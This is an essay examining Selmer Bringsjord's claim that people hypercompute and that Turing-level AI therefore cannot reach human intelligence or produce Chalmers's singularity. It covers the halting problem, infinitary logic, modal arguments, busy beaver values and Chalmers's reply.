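# Bringsjord's hypercomputing-mind objection to human-level AI and the singularity

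## Computation beyond Turing machines, and the thesis of Superminds (2003)

Selmer Bringsjord, a logician and AI researcher at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, holds that people process information in ways that no Turing machine can. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a digital computer, so if he is right, AI cannot match human intelligence as long as it stays within the limits of that model. The philosopher David Chalmers's argument for a "singularity" would then fail at its first step, as would any other argument for superintelligence that begins with human-level AI.

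Bringsjord developed his view of the mind before he argued against the singularity. He stated that view most fully in *Superminds* (2003), written with Michael Zenzen, and has not softened it since. In a 2022 interview, Mind Matters' *Transcript 218 Selmer Bringsjord*, he called the singularity "a mathematical impossibility". The mathematics behind that remark goes back to the 1930s.

### Turing machines and the halting problem

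Toby Ord's *Hypercomputation* (2002) describes the machines that Alan Turing introduced in 1936. A Turing machine has a tape of unlimited length, divided into squares that each hold one symbol, and a head that reads one square at a time. It also has a finite number of internal states, each with a short list of instructions. Each instruction specifies, for a given symbol, which symbol to replace it with, whether to move one square left or right, and which state to enter next. When no instruction applies, the machine halts, and whatever is on the tape is the output. For example, a machine can test whether a number is even by moving along a row of that many 1s, switching between two states at each 1, and writing the answer at the end.

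A function is Turing-computable if a single Turing machine gives the right output for every input. For any one yes-or-no question, some machine trivially gives the right answer, since one machine always prints "yes" and another always prints "no". The difficulty is in answering infinitely many questions with one finite table of rules.

Two other models of computation from the same decade, Alonzo Church's lambda calculus and Stephen Kleene's recursive functions, compute exactly the same functions as Turing machines, and so do later machines with extra tapes. This agreement is a large part of why most logicians accept the Church-Turing thesis, or Church's thesis. Under this thesis, a Turing machine can work out anything that a person can work out by an effective method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* explains that an effective method consists of a finite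 number of exact instructions. Turing had in mind a mathematician with endless patience and paper who uses no insight. Ord complains that many writers have stretched the thesis into a claim about everything that a mind or a physical system could do.

There are functions that no Turing machine can compute. The most famous example is the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program ever stops on any given input. Suppose some Turing machine H could do this. Then we could build a second machine, D, which takes the code of a program and uses H to determine whether that program halts when run on its own code. D then does the opposite, looping forever if H outputs yes and stopping if H outputs no. When D is run on its own code, it halts if and only if it does not halt. This is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

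A Turing machine can confirm that a program halts by running it until it stops. But no Turing machine can identify every program that never halts. Running the program isn't enough, because one that has run for a billion steps might still stop on the next.

### Machines that could do more

A machine that could take infinitely many steps and then examine them would avoid this difficulty. Hamkins and Lewis worked out the theory of such a machine in *Infinite Time Turing Machines*. It runs like an ordinary Turing machine through steps 1, 2, 3 and so on, then reaches a step, labelled ω, that comes after all of them. At step ω the head returns to the start of the tape and the machine enters a special state. Each square now shows the value on which it settled, or a 1 if it never settled. The machine then continues to ω+1, ω+2 and beyond.

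Such a machine solves the ordinary halting problem by setting aside one square with a 0 on it and simulating the program. If the program ever halts, the machine changes the 0 to a 1. At step ω, the square holds a 1 if the program halted and a 0 if it never will.

A hypercomputer, or super-Turing machine, is any mathematically defined device that computes at least one function no Turing machine computes. Bringsjord calls the boundary the Turing Limit. Hypercomputers are as well defined as Turing machines, and mathematicians prove theorems about them in the ordinary way. For example, infinite-time Turing machines cannot solve their own halting problem. Hamkins sets out the proof in a few lines in *Infinite Time Turing Machines: Supertask Computation*, using the same trick as for ordinary Turing machines, which is to run a contrary machine on its own code. Hypercomputers therefore have limits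 too, though higher ones than Turing machines have.

Nobody has built a hypercomputer, and whether anybody could is a question for physics. Ord, who surveys ten designs and thinks the subject deserves serious study, distinguishes whether the universe contains processes that no Turing machine can simulate from whether anyone could use such a process to compute a chosen function. He imagines a mineral rod whose length is an uncomputable number. Measuring the rod ever more finely would be a process beyond any Turing machine, but if nobody could find out which number the length was, the rod would be useless for mathematics. A brain could likewise contain an uncomputable process without being any better at solving problems. Other logicians, such as Martin Davis, who titled his 2004 chapter *The Myth of Hypercomputation*, have less patience with the field.

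### What Bringsjord and Zenzen claim

The first section of *Superminds* is headed "Computationalism is Dead". Bringsjord and Zenzen (2003) use "computationalism" to mean the view that human minds are information processors at or below the Turing Limit. Other writers use the word more loosely. Marcin Miłkowski, who defends computationalism and thinks that the popular objections misread it, takes its main tenet to be that the brain is a kind of information-processing mechanism. A brain that hypercomputed would presumably still fit that description, so one could accept much of Bringsjord and Zenzen's case and remain a computationalist in Miłkowski's sense.

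*Superminds* rejects computationalism and argues instead that persons are superminds. A supermind computes as an ordinary machine does, but it also hypercomputes and has a form of consciousness that is not information processing of any kind, whether above or below the Turing Limit. By the seventh chapter, the book has concluded that persons are either physical things with irreducibly non-physical properties or not physical at all.

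The book's claim about consciousness could be true even if its claim about hypercomputing were false. One chapter uses zombies, imaginary creatures that behave just like people but feel nothing, to argue that computationalism cannot account for consciousness. Even if that argument succeeds, a zombie could do a physicist's job, and a machine that did the work of physicists and engineers without any inner life would be enough for the future that singularity theorists expect. The objection has force against the singularity only if people can do something, in public, that Turing machines cannot. The heading of another section, "Why Weak AI is Invulnerable", is a little awkward for the objection, because "Weak" AI is the engineering of systems that pass set tests of behaviour.

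### Why they reject Penrose's argument

The best-known attempt to show that minds can do things Turing machines cannot starts from Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931. For any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a machine can list, Gödel constructed an arithmetical sentence, G, which amounts to "this sentence is not provable in the system". Because the system is consistent, G is unprovable in it and therefore true. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that any machine is equivalent to some such system, that the machine cannot prove its own G, that we can see that G is true, and that we are therefore not machines. The physicist Roger Penrose took up the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and rebuilt it in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). The argument has drawn "numerous objections", according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's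 *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*.

The main problem is the claim that "we can see" that G is true. We know that G is true only if we know that the system is consistent, and we don't know this for a system complicated enough to describe a human mathematician. We know only that if the system is consistent, then G is true, and a machine can derive that conditional too. Apostolos Syropoulos (2008), in *Hyperminds*, a chapter of a book on hypercomputation, reports that Panu Raatikainen made this point against a related argument by Storrs McCall.

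Bringsjord and Zenzen agree with Penrose that people are not Turing machines, but they devote a whole chapter to refuting his argument. In *A Refutation of Penrose's Godelian Case Against Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint with nearly the same title as that chapter, Bringsjord (2000) says that the argument in *Shadows of the Mind* leaves premises unstated and that writing it out formally reveals many technical faults. At best, he says, Penrose either denies the antecedent (argues from "if A then B" and "not A" to "not B"), begs the question, or shifts the meaning of a term midway. In the book, Bringsjord and Zenzen enjoy the irony that mathematical reasoning, which Penrose all but deifies, defeats his argument.

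Later work has not repaired the Gödelian argument. Gödel concluded from his theorems only that either the mind cannot be mechanised or some mathematical sentences are absolutely undecidable. Peter Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, built a formal system with the notions of truth and provability that Penrose's newer argument requires, and proved Gödel's either-or claim inside it. Reaching Penrose's conclusion from there would require ruling out absolutely undecidable sentences, which is itself a strong claim about human abilities.

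### The argument from infinitary reasoning

Bringsjord and Zenzen therefore look for a kind of human reasoning that is uncomputable on its face, and they find it in logic with infinitely long formulas. Ordinary first-order logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not", "every" and "some", allows only finite formulas. The infinitary logic known as L(ω₁,ω) also allows a formula to join infinitely many others with "and" or "or", so long as one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Here is an example from the book:

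⋁ₙ ∃x₁ … ∃xₙ ∀y (y = x₁ ∨ … ∨ y = xₙ)

The large ∨ at the front joins infinitely many statements with "or", one for each number n. The formula means that there is at most one thing, or at most two, or at most three, and so on. In other words, there are only finitely many things.

No sentence of first-order logic means "there are finitely many things". Suppose some sentence F did. Consider a list containing F and the sentences "there is at least one thing", "there are at least two things", and so on for every number. Any finite set of sentences from this list can be true together in a large enough finite world. By the compactness theorem, the entire list can then be true together. But this is a contradiction, because F would require the world to be finite and the other sentences would require it to be infinite.

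The argument built on this logic runs as follows in Syropoulos's restatement, which gives page references to the original. (His book has critics: The Brains Blog's *A Review of the Hypercomputation Literature* found "common mistakes and confusions" in it from a quick sample.)

1. Suppose, for the sake of refuting it, that all reasoning is computable.
2. Then for every case of reasoning there is a Turing machine, or something equally powerful, with a computation identical to that reasoning.
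3. For every computation of every Turing machine there is an equivalent deduction in first-order logic.
4. So every case of reasoning is identical to some deduction in first-order logic.
5. But there is a case of reasoning, namely reasoning with L(ω₁,ω), that is not identical to any deduction in first-order logic.
6. So not all reasoning is computable.

The logic is valid, and the step from computations to first-order deductions is a textbook result that Turing himself used in 1936. The argument depends on the claim that reasoning with L(ω₁,ω) matches no first-order deduction. The authors answer the complaint that the argument is unconvincing by saying that a sound argument can fail to convince anyone, as the case for a moving Earth once did. That is true, but it gives no reason to think this argument is sound.

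The standard objection is that mathematicians reason about infinite objects using finite proofs. The formula above fits on one line by using a large "or" sign, a subscript and some dots. A logician who proves something about it writes a finite string of symbols, in which each step follows from earlier ones by rules. Computers write and check such strings. Bringsjord and Zenzen anticipate this objection and reply that David Hilbert also noticed that proofs are finite strings on finite sheets of paper, and that Gödel put an end to the programme Hilbert based on this. Gödel showed, they say, that "some form of infinitistic reasoning must be employed" to prove some formulas about the whole numbers.

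I don't think Gödel's theorem can bear that weight.

 

Gödel showed that no single computable system can prove every truth about the whole numbers, but any particular truth is provable in some other system that is just as finite and checkable. Gerhard Gentzen's 1936 proof that arithmetic is consistent is a good test case because it uses a form of induction that extends beyond all the whole numbers, which anyone would count as infinitistic. Yet the proof is finite and can be carried out in ordinary set theory, a first-order theory. The same is true of the proofs in the textbook theory of L(ω₁,ω).

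The phrase "reasoning with L(ω₁,ω)" is therefore ambiguous. If it means writing the kind of proofs logicians publish, a Turing machine can match it with first-order deductions from the axioms of set theory, and the argument fails. If it means mentally going through infinitely many premises, no Turing machine could do it, but nobody has shown that any human does.

A defender can still say that the translation into set theory loses something. By the compactness argument above, no first-order theory fixes the meaning of "finite", yet mathematicians seem to understand it. This is probably the best version of the case, but it moves the dispute from what people can prove to what they understand. A machine that proved the same theorems without understanding them would be just as useful to an AI company.

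Jason Megill and Timothy Melvin argue that a Turing machine could output any mathematical claim that humans will or could produce. Humans will have produced only finitely many claims by any given moment, and for any finite list, some Turing machine can print it. A record of human mathematics therefore cannot show by itself that the people who produced it hypercomputed, though the argument leaves open how they arrived at their claims.

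### Church's thesis and irreversibility

In the book, Bringsjord also uses stories to argue against Church's thesis. He supposes that the set of all interesting stories is "productive", which means that whenever a Turing machine lists some of its members, there is a mechanical way to find another that the list misses. No Turing machine could then list the whole set. He also supposes that people decide quickly and routinely which stories are interesting, so they would have an effective method that no Turing machine has. Both suppositions are doubtful. Church's thesis also covers only following exact instructions without insight, and judging a story hardly looks like that. Bhupinder Singh Anand, in *Is there a duality in the classical acceptance of non-constructive, foundational, concepts*, reads Bringsjord as admitting that his arguments against the thesis are open to reasonable, if inconclusive,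 refutations.

The shorter argument from irreversibility is that computation is reversible and cognition is not, so cognition is not computation. The first premise rests on theorems of computability theory, and the second on introspection and physics. The weak point is the word "reversible". Every computation has an equivalent that can run backwards because it records each step. But an ordinary program that overwrites its memory keeps no such record, and one cannot recover its past from its final state. A mind could be a computation of this kind.

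### Reception, and the advice to build hypercomputers

Christian Posthoff reviewed *Superminds: People Harness Hypercomputation, and More* (2003) for the mathematics database zbMATH. Posthoff recommended it to anyone interested in human and machine intelligence, but warned that it is not easy to read and found some of its arguments "too passionate". The review's example was the eighth objection in the chapter on irreversibility, which concerns chess. One can go through the positions of a game in reverse order, although the reversed sequence is not a legal game, and the discussion then turns to a chessboard on another planet where the wind has blown the pieces into a position. Posthoff wondered what could follow from such thought experiments, and would rather have discussed what people should do about computer decisions that they cannot understand or check and that may be better than their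 own.

Logicians were arguing about the book's thesis within a year. On a mailing list for the foundations of mathematics, Timothy Chow set out an objection to hypercomputation that starts by supposing someone gives him a hypercomputer. Syropoulos (2004), in *The Myth of Hypercomputation*, a post in that thread, replied that on Bringsjord and Zenzen's view Chow's mind is already a hypercomputer, so nobody needs to give him one. Syropoulos could not tell whether their theory was correct, but could not believe that his own mind was just a Turing machine. William Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, a draft for a debate book in which Bringsjord was to take the "No" side, holds that no argument for the uncomputability of cognition has been generally accepted. After *Superminds*, Bringsjord offered new arguments, in 2004 from the halting problem and in 2006 from the busy beaver function, which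 is also uncomputable.

Posthoff found the last chapter the easiest to accept. It contains eight prescriptions for the practice of AI, among them to build artificial animals before artificial persons and to study how people acquire language. The first is "Building Consciously Harnessable Hypercomputers is Hard, but Push Ahead Anyway". This advice is in tension with the later objection to the singularity, which works only if AI stays at the Turing level. If people hypercompute with their brains, then physics allows hypercomputing, and engineers might one day build machines that do the same. If people hypercompute with something non-physical, as the book's seventh chapter allows, then machines may well be stuck below the Turing Limit, but the objection now depends on dualism as well as on a disputed argument about infinitary logic.

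## Two later arguments that people hypercompute (2004 and 2006)

In *The modal argument for hypercomputing minds*, Bringsjord and Arkoudas (2004) accept that the arguments of Gödel, Lucas and Penrose all fail. They instead offer a proof in modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity. They argue that since it is mathematically possible for human minds to be hypercomputers, they are in fact hypercomputers.

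### The modal argument

A reviewer for zbMATH boiled *The modal argument for hypercomputing minds* down to three statements, which run roughly as follows:

1. No Turing machine could possibly solve the halting problem.
2. A person could possibly solve it.
3. So people can compute more than Turing machines can.

"Possibly" here means mathematically and logically possible, whether or not the laws of physics allow it. Statement 1 is Turing's theorem. Statement 2 rests on the fact that we can imagine someone carrying out infinitely many steps in a finite time. If the first step takes a minute, the second half a minute, the third a quarter and so on, the whole series takes two minutes. Someone who simulated a program at this rate would know after two minutes whether it ever halts. The idea is older than the electronic computer. In reply to the claim that it is logically impossible for a man to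 run through all the digits of π, Bertrand Russell said it was only "medically impossible" (quoted in Jack Copeland's *Accelerating Turing Machines*, 2002).

The reviewer's verdict was that it is "certainly possible for a person to find this argument less than convincing".

Statements 1 and 2 do imply that persons are not Turing machines, because if a person were a certain Turing machine, whatever was possible for one would be possible for the other. But a computationalist has no reason to grant statement 2. If people are Turing machines, it is impossible for anyone to solve the halting problem, even if it is easy to picture someone doing so. Similarly, someone who knows no chemistry can picture water without hydrogen, even though such water is impossible.

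The same style of reasoning supports the opposite conclusion. It seems possible that some person is identical to a Turing machine of a certain kind. In standard modal logic, distinct things could not have been identical, so if a person and a machine could be identical, they are. The two arguments cannot both be right, and both rely on what seems possible when we imagine it. In *Ideal Negative Conceivability and the Halting Problem*, Martínez argues that even a reasoner with none of our limitations might be unable to rule out something impossible.

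In *An Argument for P = NP* (2017), Bringsjord gives a modal argument that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Most complexity theorists reject this conclusion.

### Imagining a faster machine

If a person may speed up without limit in the story, a machine may too. Copeland points out that Turing's definition doesn't limit how long each step takes, so a machine that does each step in half the time of the previous step is still a Turing machine. He describes one that handles the halting problem as an infinite-time Turing machine does, by changing a 0 on a chosen square to a 1 if the program being tested halts. If the first step takes a minute, anyone who looks at the square after two minutes can read the answer.

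Copeland reconciles this with Turing's theorem by distinguishing two senses of "compute". A machine computes a function internally if it produces the answer and then halts or otherwise indicates by itself that it has finished. Turing proved that no Turing machine can compute the halting function in that sense. The accelerating machine computes it only externally, because when the simulated program never halts, neither does the machine, and the user needs a clock to know when to read the answer.

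The modal argument works only if "solve" means the same thing throughout. If reading the square after two minutes counts as solving the halting problem, then a Turing machine could solve it and statement 1 is false. If it doesn't count, the imagined person hasn't solved it either, because an endless list of steps has no last step after which to announce a result. Copeland notes that ordinary human computers finish and hand in their work, while an accelerating one never reaches that point.

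Copeland had already questioned Bringsjord about this. In a 2001 paper on a different topic, Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci imagined a clerk following symbol-processing rules at ever-increasing speed, and Copeland asked what condition the clerk would be in afterwards. One of Copeland's machines writes out every digit of π by moving along its tape faster and faster. Under Newton's equations, its writing head has left the universe by the end, so a clerk who did the same would also be gone and couldn't report anything.

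A defender can extend the story so that at two minutes the clerk stops, looks at the paper and sees the answer. But an engineer can also add a clock and a hooter to an accelerating machine, and Copeland shows how a device with such parts could compute the halting function internally. The defender might answer that this device is no longer a Turing machine, whereas the improved clerk is still a person. That is true, but a laptop with impossibly fast circuits and a hooter would still be the same laptop, so by this reasoning laptops are hypercomputers too.

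I think the laptop example shows why the conclusion is of little use against AI. Perhaps neither a person nor a laptop is identical to a Turing machine, which is a mathematical object, but it doesn't follow that either can compute more than a Turing machine can in the actual world. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues that physical limits on how much information a region of space can hold rule out computers that keep halving their step time. Those limits would apply to brains too.

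### The busy beaver function

Bringsjord and several colleagues based their next argument on a single uncomputable function. They finished a draft of *A new Gödelian argument for hypercomputing minds* (2005) in September 2005 and published it in 2006. They meant the argument to be "formidable, not conclusive".

The function comes from the mathematician Tibor Radó, who introduced it in 1962. Take all the Turing machines with n states and two symbols, 0 and 1, and start each on a tape of 0s. Some run forever. Among those that halt, Σ(n) is the largest number of 1s that any of them leaves behind. With two states, A and B, the winner follows four rules:

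- A reading 0: write 1, move right, go to B.
- A reading 1: write 1, move left, go to B.
- B reading 0: write 1, move left, go to A.
- B reading 1: write 1, move right, halt.

It halts after six steps with four 1s on the tape. No two-state machine that halts leaves more 1s, so Σ(2) = 4. The table below combines the values of Σ from Hertel's *Hypercomputing Minds* (2020) with the step counts from Aaronson's *Striking new Beeping Busy Beaver champion* (2021). Both sources give only lower bounds for five states, but a 2024 proof showed that these bounds are exact.

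| States | Most 1s, Σ(n) | Most steps before halting | Year of proof for the step count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | trivial |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 1963 |
| 3 | 6 | 21 | 1963 |
| 4 | 13 | 107 | 1983 |
| 5 | 4,098 | 47,176,870 | 2024 |

The jump at five states is an early sign of how Σ behaves. It eventually outgrows every computable function. To see why, take any computable function f that never decreases. A machine with k states can write k 1s. Some fixed number of further states, c, is enough to double that row to 2k, work out f(2k), and leave f(2k) + 1 1s on the tape. The combined machine has k + c states, so

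Σ(k + c) ≥ f(2k) + 1.

When k is at least c, k + c is at most 2k. Since Σ never decreases, Σ(2k) is then greater than f(2k). A small adjustment covers odd numbers. The result holds for every computable function because each one lies at or below some computable function that never decreases.

Σ is therefore uncomputable, and the practical obstacle is the halting problem. Hertel counts 24¹⁰ five-state machines, about 63 trillion, and finding Σ(5) requires knowing which of them never halt.

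### From busy beavers to minds

A remark by Gödel about Turing inspired the 2006 paper. Gödel took Turing to be assuming that a finite mind can have only finitely many distinguishable states. Gödel replied that the number may be finite at each stage of a mind's development, but "there is no reason why this number should not converge to infinity". The zbMATH review of *A new Gödelian argument for hypercomputing minds* places the remark in Gödel's 1951 Gibbs lecture, but Hertel cites a different text, in another volume of Gödel's collected works.

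In Hertel's restatement, the argument sets two claims against each other:

- **C (computationalism):** every person is identical to some Turing machine whose complexity is at most k, for some fixed number k.
- **A:** if the human mind can compute Σ(n), it can eventually compute Σ(n + 1).

People know Σ(1). By A, they can go on to Σ(2), Σ(3), and so on through every n. No single Turing machine can do that, so if A is true, C is false. The limit k matters because without it a mind could become a larger machine for each new value. Gödel's remark is relevant to this limit because a mind whose number of states grew without end would eventually exceed any fixed k.

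But growth by itself doesn't take a mind past the Turing Limit. One fixed Turing machine can simulate an endless series of ever-larger machines if some program generates the series. To pass that limit, a mind would have to grow in an uncomputable way, and neither Gödel's remark nor claim A explains how it could.

A also has to mean that people would eventually know they have the right value of Σ(n), not just that they would eventually settle on it, because an ordinary program can do that too. A Turing machine can run all the n-state machines side by side and display the highest score so far. At some point the display reaches Σ(n) and never changes again, although nobody watching can tell when this has happened. Computer scientists call this trial-and-error computation. Rapaport (2018), in *Comments on Bringsjord's "Logicist Remarks"*, counts it among the interesting kinds of super-Turing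 computation, but says that the theory behind it is well understood and that people don't usually take it to refute the Church-Turing thesis.

The evidence for that is a handful of successes. But some Turing machine can print any finite list, including any list of values of Σ. No single machine can give Σ(n) for every n, and a person's success at n = 1 to 5 is no sign that the person can. Bringsjord and Clark (2006) concede much the same in *For Problems Sufficiently Hard . . . AI Needs CogSci*, where they write that one can accept computationalism and still hold that people solve particular cases of an unsolvable problem. When Syropoulos defended the book's thesis in 2004, he observed that many expert programmers can tell whether a simple program will loop forever, which many programs can also do.

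Hertel nevertheless presents progress on Σ(5) as "a bit more evidence" for hypercomputing minds. Standard methods had left 1,676,482 five-state machines undecided, and Hertel showed that 1,468,620 of them never halt. Hertel's method records the tape as a pair of numbers, looks for a pattern in them, and proves by automated induction that the pattern continues forever. This seems odd evidence that minds surpass computers, since a computer ran the proofs.

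### The fifth value, the sixth and beyond

An online collaboration called bbchallenge solved the five-state case in 2024 and published its paper, *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, in 2025. It skipped machines that duplicate others, which left 181,385,789, and determined whether each of these halts. Programs called deciders, which each recognise certain kinds of endless behaviour, settled nearly all of them. About a dozen machines needed individual proofs. The proof assistant Coq checked the entire result.

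Bringsjord and Clark had expected human vision to play a larger part. They described "Christmas tree" machines, whose heads sweep back and forth along the tape and add another copy of the middle section on each sweep. A person looking at a printout of the tape can see that the machine will never halt. Bringsjord and Clark concluded that to find ever larger values of Σ "it seems necessary to model human visual reasoning". For five states, it was enough for people to find such patterns and write programs that detect them. This took considerable ingenuity, but the finished proof is a finite text that a Turing machine can check, and a machine that listed every possible proof would eventually have found it.

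The sixth value is far larger than the first five. Readers of Aaronson's *Busy Beaver Updates* were already discussing 10↑↑15, a tower of fifteen 10s, each the exponent of the one below. In June 2025 a bbchallenge contributor known as mxdys raised the lower bound to a tower of ten million 10s.

Besides size, there is the difficulty of proving whether particular machines halt. In 2024 the collaboration found a six-state machine, nicknamed Antihydra, that in effect starts with the number 8 and keeps multiplying by 3/2, rounding down each time. It halts only if, at some point, it has produced more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. This looks very unlikely, but as of 2025 nobody had proved that it never happens, and nobody can establish the exact value of Σ(6) without knowing whether it does.

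For large enough n, the usual axioms of mathematics cannot prove the value of Σ(n). A programmer can write a Turing machine that searches for a contradiction in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and halts only if it finds one. Suppose this machine has n states and ZFC could prove the maximum number of steps for n-state machines that halt. ZFC could then prove that the machine never halts, by running it for that many steps and checking that it is still running. That would be a proof in ZFC that ZFC is consistent, which Gödel showed is impossible if ZFC is consistent. The same reasoning applies to Σ with a slightly larger machine. In 2016 Adam Yedidia and Aaronson built a machine with 7,910 states whose behaviour ZFC cannot settle, and by 2023 others had reduced the number to 745. In *The Busy Beaver Frontier*, Aaronson asks whether 20 states might be enough.

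These results don't refute claim A. People could adopt new axioms, and Gödel hoped they would. But they would have to keep choosing true ones indefinitely, and set theorists already disagree about which axioms to add to ZFC. The successes so far aren't evidence that people can do this, because mathematicians didn't need new axioms to achieve them.

### Whether observation could confirm hypercomputation

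Martin Davis, who objected to hypercomputation in general, complained that proposed hypercomputers give uncomputable results only because their designers put uncomputable numbers in. For example, Hava Siegelmann's neural networks can compute more than Turing machines can if their connection strengths can be arbitrary real numbers, specified to infinitely many digits. Zenil and Hernandez-Quiroz (2007), in *On the Possible Computational Power of the Human Mind*, report Davis's reply that the extra power disappears if the connection strengths are computable, even when they are irrational.

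Davis and others also argue that no finite set of observations could confirm hypercomputation. Suppose someone claims to have a box that solves the halting problem. However many questions it answers correctly, its answers form a finite list, which some Turing machine could also produce. The record of human mathematics is finite too, so some Turing machine could produce it as well.

The best answer is that this is also true of ordinary computing. Nobody has tested an addition program on every pair of numbers, and a large enough lookup table would match it on every test anyone has run. We still believe the program adds because we understand how it works. If a well-tested physical theory implied that the box solved the halting problem, and the box was right in every case people could check, we could reasonably believe that it did. Its verdicts would remain open to checking, since a program it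 classified as never halting might halt the next day, and mathematicians might later prove some of its other verdicts.

Despite the objection, we could still know that a system hypercomputes, but we would need a theory of its mechanism as well as a run of right answers. Nobody has such a theory for the brain. Siegelmann's networks are perhaps the closest candidate, but they need infinitely precise connections. Zenil and Hernandez-Quiroz note that noise limits the precision even of analogue electronics, and living neurons are noisy too.

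## The 2012 journal paper against Chalmers, and Chalmers's reply

In 2012 Bringsjord used this theory of the mind to argue against the first detailed philosophical case for a singularity, *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (Chalmers, 2010). Chalmers had set out his argument in premises, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false. The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* then ran a symposium on the article with 26 contributions, including Bringsjord's *Belief in The Singularity is Logically Brittle*. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers (2012) counted about seven of the contributors as wholehearted sceptics. Only three of the seven, including Bringsjord, dealt with his premises in detail.

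### Chalmers's premises

By "singularity" Chalmers means an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of machines designs a more intelligent one. The statistician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. A machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could design something better than itself. Chalmers breaks the reasoning into steps:

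1. Before long, there will be AI.
2. Soon after there is AI, there will be AI+.
3. Soon after there is AI+, there will be AI++.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"AI" here means a system at least as intelligent as an average person. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and AI++ is as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. In 2010 Chalmers thought human-level AI was more likely than not to arrive before 2100, but he would have been surprised to see it before about 2040.

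Each step also has the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision to ban the research. Lacking that ability does not count as a defeater, so if people cannot make a machine as intelligent as themselves, step 1 is false even with the condition.

Chalmers's main support for step 1 is brain emulation. He argues that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it before long, and that the emulation will be an AI. To emulate a brain is to simulate its internal workings closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. Chalmers thinks this is possible because computers can simulate physical processes as closely as anyone likes, down to the smallest scale. A hypercomputing brain would be an exception, because if neurons did something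 that no Turing machine can compute, even a very detailed digital simulation might never reproduce what the brain does. In his 2012 reply, Chalmers allowed this century for simulating the brain's cells and connections, another century for any structure still missing, and a third for the body and its surroundings.

Step 2 requires a method of making AI that people can easily improve. Having babies is not such a method, and brain emulation may not be one either, since a more exact copy of a brain is no cleverer than the original. Machine learning and ordinary programming look more promising. Step 3 assumes that a more intelligent system is proportionally better at designing intelligent systems, and Chalmers regards this assumption as the most crucial. If a 10% gain led only to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5% and so on, intelligence would level off about 21% above where it started.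 Thorstad (2024) attacks growth assumptions of this kind in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. That criticism doesn't involve the Turing Limit, so it could succeed even if every human mind were a Turing machine.

### Bringsjord's two arguments

Chalmers summarises Bringsjord's paper as a main argument and a secondary one. In both, M2 refers to systems at the level of Turing machines and M3 to systems above that level.

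The main argument is that systems at M2 can never create systems at M3. So if the first AI is at M2, everything it creates will be at M2, and so will everything those systems create, however long the series runs. This is mathematical induction, which Chalmers also uses to get from AI+ to AI++. If AI++ has to be at M3, it never arrives, and one of Chalmers's premises must be false.

The secondary argument is that people are at M3 and AI is confined to M2, so AI never reaches the human level. On this argument, step 1 fails, which makes the later steps irrelevant.

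The argument about creation is weaker than it looks unless one also accepts the claim about people. If people are at M2, it's hard to see why something far more intelligent would have to be at M3. If people are at M3, AI++ presumably would have to be there too, but then an AI confined to M2 has already fallen short at step 1. The objection therefore depends mostly on the argument that Chalmers calls secondary.

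### The proof that Turing-level AI cannot match a hypercomputing person

The secondary argument uses a function h that gives 1 if a program halts when run on its own code and 0 if it runs forever.

1. Some person computes h.
2. Every AI is a Turing machine.
3. No Turing machine computes h.
4. So some person computes a function that no AI computes.

Line 3 is Turing's theorem, and line 4 follows from the other three. The busy beaver function, or any other uncomputable function, would work equally well in place of h.

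For any AI that judges whether programs halt, Turing's proof constructs a contrary program that the AI gets wrong or never answers. The person in line 1 gets it right, but another AI might too, because the program contradicts only the first AI's verdicts. No single program makes every AI fail, so the person's advantage over all possible AIs shows up only across the infinite range of programs.

To conclude that AI is less intelligent than people, one needs a further premise that connects intelligence with computing functions. The premise could be that one system is more intelligent than another if it can compute everything the other can and something else. If it only had to compute something the other cannot, two systems might each be more intelligent than the other. With unlimited time and paper, a person can carry out the instructions of any Turing machine, so under the proposed premise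 the person in line 1 would be more intelligent than every AI.

Real people have neither. A phone can finish in a second a calculation that would take a person a lifetime by hand, so within practical limits the person can no longer compute everything the machine can. The person's advantage also changes once the range is finite. A Turing machine can determine which programs up to n bits long halt if it is given a single number, the count of how many do. It runs all the programs side by side until that many have stopped, and the rest will never stop. The count has at most n + 1 binary digits.

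This method wouldn't work for building an AI, because the wait would be absurdly long and no Turing machine can compute the count for every n. But for any finite set of the person's answers, some Turing machine can produce them, and the same is true of the finite record of human mathematics. The conclusion that AI is less intelligent therefore requires a measure of intelligence that gives decisive weight to abilities over an infinite range, most of which nobody will ever use.

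### Whether intelligence depends on computational class

Chalmers rejects measuring intelligence by computational class. He argues that if people are at M2, then so are mice, apes and Einstein, even though their intelligence differs enormously. Bringsjord gives no reason to think that anyone is near the top of M2, so there may be plenty of room above Einstein for AI+ and AI++. Chalmers says that this use of "intelligence" is so far from the word's ordinary sense that it has no bearing on his argument.

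Bringsjord thinks the kind of processing matters. In *General Intelligence and Hypercomputation*, he rejects the creed that intelligence consists in processing information because he finds it too coarse. In his 2022 interview with Mind Matters, he separated "shallow AI" from "real AI". A system is shallow if it computes some function that takes a little intelligence, perhaps no more than an insect's. Real AI has to match or exceed people's most remarkable intellectual skills. He could say that the distance from a mouse to Einstein crosses this division, so it doesn't indicate how much room there is above Einstein.

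He could also use Chalmers's stipulation that a gain in speed alone is not a gain in intelligence. A patient person with enough paper could carry out the program of any AI++ at M2, one instruction at a time, and get the same outputs. The AI++ would then seem to be only a faster version of the person, and so no more intelligent.

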